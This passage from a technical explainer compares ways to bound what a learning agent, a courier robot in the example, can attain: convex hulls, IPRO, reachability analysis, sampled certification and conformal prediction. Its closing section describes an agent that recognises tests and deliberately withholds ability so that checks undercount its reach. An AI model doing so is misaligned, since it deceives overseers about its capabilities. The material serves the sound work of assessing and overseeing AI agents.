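3. They stop when some d + 1 of the outcomes enclose x.

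They couldn't prove how many policies this takes. If the outcomes were scattered evenly in all directions around x, the average would be 2d + 1, or five policies for two metrics. Their experiments in random environments also suggest that the number grows in proportion to d. An earlier sketch of the design, *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, took the corners from policies that each maximise some weighted sum of the metrics, which tend to give a larger simplex because they lie at the edge of the attainable set.

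Even a poor reference policy gives a triangle inside the attainable set, though a smaller one, as long as its outcome is correctly known. If the outcome is wrong, the triangle may extend outside the set. For example, if a learner credits the night route with nine parcels instead of eight, the triangle includes (9, 5.5), which no policy produces.

Errors can also add up over an episode. After every step, the agent uses the reference policies' values in the new state to calculate what remains of its aspiration. If those values are inconsistent from one step to the next by 0.05 parcels, always in the same direction, the average will be off by a full parcel after 20 steps.

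If every measured corner is known to be within a distance ε of its true position, the company can add a safety margin by moving each side of the measured outline inwards by ε. The smaller shape will lie inside the true hull. The request for five parcels is about 0.26 units inside the triangle of idling, road and night route, so it would still be attainable with errors of 0.25 at every corner. But this margin applies only to the starting state, and an agent that plans step by step needs accurate values in every state it might reach.

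### Outer sets from limits on weighted sums

To build an outer approximation, pick a list of weights w and find the highest weighted sum that any policy can achieve. Every attainable vector v then satisfies

w · v ≤ max over π in Π of w · V^π(s)

The vectors that satisfy this inequality form a *half-space*, meaning everything on one side of a straight line (or of a flat surface, with more metrics). The attainable set lies inside every such half-space, so it also lies inside their intersection. For the courier, a few sets of weights are enough:

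| Limits added | Area that remains |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 parcels and 0 to 6 kWh | 60 |
| At least half a kWh per parcel | 35 |
| At most one kWh per parcel | 17 |
| Parcels plus four times the kWh is at most 30 | 15 |

The half-kWh limit, for example, comes from a weight of 1 on parcels and −2 on kWh. With these weights, idling and the shortcut both score 0 and every other policy scores less. The last row leaves exactly the true triangle. Each maximisation also improves the inner set, because the maximising policy adds a corner to it.

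Suppose that the robot never goes through the garden during training, and the highest parcel count found is 8. The first limit is then 8 instead of 10. The other limits in the table are still right, because idling and the road happen to reach them. But the supposed outer set now excludes a tenth of the attainable set, including the shortcut and the target (9, 5.25).

Adding more limits makes this worse. With a weight of 5.5 on parcels and −8 on kWh, idling and the night route score 0. The robot has found nothing better, so the limit is set at 0, although the shortcut would score 15. This limit shrinks the outer set to the triangle of idling, road and night route, which is also the inner set. An engineer who sees that the two sets match would normally conclude that the map is complete, but both leave out half of the attainable outcomes. With a flower meter, the same mistake would make the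 outer set wrongly rule out trampling.

The best score a learner has found is a lower bound on the maximum, but an outer set needs an upper bound. An upper bound that is too high only makes the outer set larger than necessary. Physical facts can supply an upper bound, such as the 12 parcels that fit on the robot's rack. An analyst with a complete model of the environment can also prove one. The analyst assigns each state a number U, with zero at the end of the episode, and checks that for every state and action, U is at least the immediate weighted gain plus the average U of the next state. Working backwards from the end, the analyst can then show that no policy can earn more than U from any state. The check has to include the states behind the gate, so again someone has to know what is there.

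Some learning algorithms come with a proven bound on how far their result can be from the optimum. Qiu and colleagues have an agent explore before anyone states a preference, directing it to where its estimates of rewards and transitions are least certain. Afterwards, the learning error is at most ε for any preference. The number of exploration rounds needed grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many. A supervisor could add ε to the learner's result to get a valid upper limit on what is attainable. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and it doesn't carry over to a neural network whose training has plateaued.

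### Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation

An intersection of half-spaces is always convex, so it can't follow the dents that a front may have when policies aren't allowed to randomise. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) introduces Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which cuts away rectangular blocks instead. IPRO assumes that more of every metric is better, so the courier's energy use is counted as a negative quantity.

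IPRO relies on an *oracle*, a solver that takes a reference point and either returns a Pareto-optimal policy that beats the point on every metric, or reports that no such policy exists. Either answer shrinks the area that could hold an undiscovered compromise:

- If the oracle returns a policy, IPRO discards everything that the policy dominates. It also rules out everything that would beat the policy on every metric, since the policy would otherwise not be Pareto-optimal.
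- If the oracle finds nothing, IPRO rules out everything that would beat the reference point on every metric. (In practice, an oracle may ignore improvements smaller than a chosen tolerance τ.)

Let V be the set of outcomes found so far and U the set of most optimistic corners of the area that remains. Röpke and colleagues prove that no undiscovered compromise is further from the nearest known one than

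max over u in U of min over v in V of ‖u − v‖∞

where ‖u − v‖∞ is the largest difference on any single metric.

Take the courier with its slow mode, which delivers 4 parcels for 2.5 kWh, and customers who won't accept random choices. IPRO first optimises each metric alone and finds the shortcut and idling. The only optimistic corner is then (10, 0), or ten parcels for no energy, and it is 5 away from the shortcut. The algorithm continues like this:

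| Request to the oracle | Answer | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0 parcels for less than 5 kWh | Slow mode, (4, 2.5) | 2.5 |
| More than 4 parcels for less than 5 kWh | None | 2.5 |
| More than 0 parcels for less than 2.5 kWh | None | 0 |

After three requests, the company has the whole front and a proof that nothing is missing.

If the oracle is a learner that fails to find the slow mode, it returns "none" for the first request. IPRO then rules out every outcome with more than 0 parcels and less than 5 kWh, the error bound drops from 5 to 0, and the algorithm stops. The true error is 4, the distance from the slow mode to idling. Röpke and colleagues include a correction for faulty oracles. If a later policy beats a point that IPRO had ruled out, the algorithm goes back, corrects the faulty result and reuses the other results where it can. In this example, the algorithm stops before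 it can find such a policy, so the error is never corrected.

Exact oracles exist for some problems. With a known model, finitely many states and actions, and policies that may randomise, a computer can find the required policy in reasonable time. Röpke and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard for deterministic policies with memory, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They used three deep reinforcement learning methods as oracles instead. On Deep Sea Treasure, two of them recovered the whole front in every run. In a task with four objectives, the largest distance to an undiscovered compromise averaged 2.84 with one method and 15.02 with another. This difference came from the oracle, since the algorithm and the theorem were the same. Röpke and colleagues estimated the true front by pooling the results of every method they tested, so the real distances could be larger.

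The number of requests, each of which may require training another policy, also grows quickly with the number of metrics. If each metric spans ten steps of size τ, IPRO needs at most 10² − 9² = 19 requests for two metrics, but up to 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 for four.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Engineers who work on aircraft and robots usually ask about physical states instead of average totals. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* finds the starting states from which a system can reach a given region within a time limit, or can't avoid reaching it. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, explain the method using a function l(x), commonly the distance from state x to the region, counted as negative inside it. Each way of controlling the system has a closest approach, the smallest l along its path. When the region is one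 to avoid, the value V(x) is the largest closest approach that any control can achieve from x. If V(x) is zero or less, the system will enter the region whichever control is used.

For example, suppose the courier is rolling straight towards the flower bed at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2²/(2 · 1) = 2 metres to stop. If it can't steer, it will hit the bed from any position closer than that.

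The owner of the bed may instead want to know whether the robot *could* get in if it tried. The calculation then uses the smallest closest approach rather than the largest. The answer holds for every policy, so it doesn't depend on guessing what the robot was trained to do.

V satisfies a differential equation that a computer can solve on a grid, working back from the deadline. But with 100 grid points per variable, five variables need ten billion points and nine need a billion billion. Lin and Bansal call grids practically intractable beyond about five variables. Instead of using a grid, a program called DeepReach trains a neural network to satisfy the equation. This can handle more variables, but the network may be badly wrong in places its training samples missed.

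Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, turn such a network into true inner and outer bounds. Suppose that the network misses the correct value at the deadline by at most ε₁ and violates the differential equation by at most ε₂ everywhere. They prove that its error at time t, with a deadline of T, is at most

ε = ε₁ + ε₂ · (T − t)

With ε₁ = 0.02 metres, ε₂ = 0.01 metres per second and ten seconds left, ε is 0.12 metres. If the network predicts that the robot will come no closer than 0.1 metres, the company can't rule out a collision. A state is certain to lead into the region if its predicted value is below −ε, and certain not to if the value is above ε.

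To establish ε₁ and ε₂, Solanki and colleagues use a solver that checks the whole continuous range of states, including those between samples. If it finds a violation, they train the network further near that point and run the solver again, until it proves that no violation remains. An outer bound needs this kind of proof, but the method requires known equations of motion and a lot of computing, and no algorithm can settle every query of this kind. Their detailed case study has only two variables, position and speed.

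### What sampled tests can certify

For larger systems, researchers settle for statements about probability. Lin and Bansal draw N starting states at random from a region that a network labels safe, run the learned policy from each, and count the failures, k. If

sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

then with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the region is unsafe. C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. The left side is the probability of k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε.

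When k is zero, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. It works equally well with successes in place of failures. If the courier does not deliver ten parcels on any of 300 test days, its success rate with that policy in those conditions is below about 1% at 95% confidence, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049.

Lin and Bansal tested three simulated cars that had to avoid one another, a system with nine variables. An earlier method, which allowed no failures in the samples, certified a region with a volume of 0.56 as 99.999% safe. When they allowed some failures, they certified a volume of 0.81 as 99.974% safe. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, they couldn't certify any region at 99.99%. After retraining the network on the simulated results of its own policy, they certified a volume of 0.19. Any state from which the learned policy stays safe belongs to the set of states from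 which some policy stays safe, so the certified regions are inner approximations of that set, apart from the permitted share of errors.

Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, certify regions during a simulated drone race, where each decision has to be quick. They accept a 10% risk, which takes only 158 samples at 99.9% confidence. To extend a region, they sample starting states from a ball around a point on its edge. If any run fails, they shrink the ball to exclude the nearest failure and draw a fresh batch. Only the last batch, in which every run succeeds, counts as verification, because they used the earlier failures to set the ball's size. They leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work. Each new batch is another chance to pass by luck, and the simplest correction is to multiply the 0.1% chance of error by the maximum number of batches. Over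 500 starts, their drone overtook its opponent safely more often than the alternatives did. However, they point out that the certified risk applies to states drawn by the sampler, and a race may visit different ones.

An omission can also be serious even when its probability is small. Suppose the courier ends up in the pond on one day in a thousand. A map that omits the pond misses only 0.1% of days, which satisfies a 1% limit, but the pond may be far from every place on the map. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) calculate how many samples would guarantee that every reachable state lies within a distance r of the estimated set. Suppose the starting region has a radius of 10r and the motion can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 2.7. They prove that any method based on independent samples will fail more than 5% of the time on some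 system if it uses fewer than about 210 samples for two variables, or 7.3 million for six. In their experiments, choosing the samples more cleverly reduced the number needed but not how fast it grew. These results all assume fixed rules of motion, with no variation in the policy.

### Conformal prediction

A supervisor often wants a margin of error around a single prediction, such as "eight parcels, give or take one". *Conformal prediction* can provide this margin for any predictor, even a poor one. It relies on *calibration*, which measures how large the errors are by comparing predictions with results on cases not used in training.

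Suppose the company submits 99 calibration requests to the courier and records how far each prediction is from the result. For 90% coverage, the recipe is:

1. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
2. Take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
3. Use it as the margin on either side of the next prediction.

If the 90th smallest error is 1.2 parcels, a prediction of 8 becomes an interval from 6.8 to 9.2. This works because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th. The errors can follow any distribution, as long as shuffling the next request in with the calibration requests would make no statistical difference.

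The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. With 99 errors, the true coverage of a particular margin typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a stricter guarantee, which holds with a stated confidence for the set actually built. For the courier, taking the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th would give at least 90% coverage with about 97% confidence.

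*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) puts conformal margins around a learned model's predictions of the next state, then checks whether the system is likely to stay within a safe region over a number of steps. A second network approximates the margins so that the policy can learn to pass the check. Training may lead the policy towards states where the approximate margins are too narrow, so the finished policy needs new calibration runs.

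If conditions drift, the company can adjust the margin as results come in. Suppose it widens the margin by 0.9 of a small step after every miss and narrows it by 0.1 of that step after every hit. If the margin stays within some range, the widening and narrowing must balance, so in the long run 10% of the intervals miss, even if the days don't resemble one another. But when the neighbour locks the gate, the intervals will still miss for a while, and the company will learn about the change from failed orders.

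### Intervals for a target chosen afterwards

Suppose the map lists 50 targets, each with a 95% interval. On average, 2.5 of the intervals will be wrong. But the supervisor wants only one target, and the optimizer's curse makes the target with the highest prediction more likely to have a wrong interval. If all 50 targets are truly equal and the errors are independent and normally distributed, that target's interval is wrong 72% of the time.

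The effect can be large in real data too. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) reports an experiment on house prices using intervals with a nominal coverage of 90%. Only 61.51% of the intervals for the selected houses contained the true price, compared with 91.43% for a method that accounted for the selection.

*Online Control of the False Coverage Rate and False Sign Rate* (2019) explains that, without further assumptions about the data, intervals would have to be infinitely long to guarantee 90% coverage at every individual target the supervisor might pick. Coverage can still be guaranteed for a stated way of selecting targets.

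The main idea is to apply the same selection to the calibration data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes. If the supervisor considers only requests with a prediction of at least nine parcels, the margin should come only from calibration requests with such predictions. If one calibration request in ten qualifies, the company needs about 990 calibration requests to get 99 usable errors. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) extends this to more complicated rules, including picking the top few candidates, as long as the order of the calibration data doesn't affect the selection.

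A simpler correction gives at least a 95% probability that all 50 intervals hold at once. The company divides the 5% allowance equally, so each interval may be wrong 0.1% of the time. The conformal recipe then uses the error in position 0.999 × (n + 1), where n is the number of calibration errors. That position exists only if n is at least 999, and with exactly 999 errors it is the largest. The resulting intervals are wide, but the supervisor can pick a target from the list by any method. The guarantee doesn't cover a 51st target that wasn't on the list. Shrinkage instead corrects the winning estimate itself and needs an assumption about how the policies differ.

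### Untested policies, new conditions and uncooperative agents

The bounds differ most in what they still guarantee when something departs from the tests:

| Bound | Holds for untested policies? | Holds in changed conditions? | Holds if the agent withholds ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull of exactly evaluated policies | Only for mixtures of those policies | No | Yes, but the agent may refuse to deliver |
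| Limits from physical facts or a proof | Yes | While the facts or the model stay true | Yes |
| Limits from a learner's best result | No | No | No |
| IPRO | If the oracle is exact | No | If the oracle doesn't depend on the agent's own attempts |
| Solver-checked reachability | Yes | For disturbances in the model | If the calculation lets the agent try to reach the hazard |
| Sampling and conformal prediction | No | Sometimes, after reweighting | No |

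Reweighting works when the company knows how much more or less common each condition has become. If half of the calibration days had snow and 90% of days now do, each snowy day's error should count 1.8 times and each dry day's 0.2 times. But if the gate was open on every calibration day, reweighting can't account for a locked gate, because there are no locked-gate days to reweight.

Conformal prediction can partly cover new policies. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, a new controller affects the calibrated quantity only through the error of the underlying model. The courier company could likewise calibrate a model of how the robot moves and apply it to routes that no robot has driven, as long as the model is equally accurate there. That is a large assumption for a path behind a gate that the robot has never passed.

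An agent that recognises tests undermines sampling and conformal bounds more directly, because test days and ordinary days no longer come from the same distribution. The 300 failures would still bound how often the robot delivers ten parcels on test days, but not on ordinary days. Replacing the tests with IPRO doesn't help if the oracle trains the same robot, since a robot that avoids the garden on purpose will make the oracle return "none".

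The owner gets a firmer answer from a reachability calculation in which the robot does everything it can to get into the flower bed. But the calculation needs a model of the garden. If the model has an unbroken hedge where the real hedge has a gap, the solver can correctly prove that the robot can't get through in the model, but the real robot can still drive through the gap.
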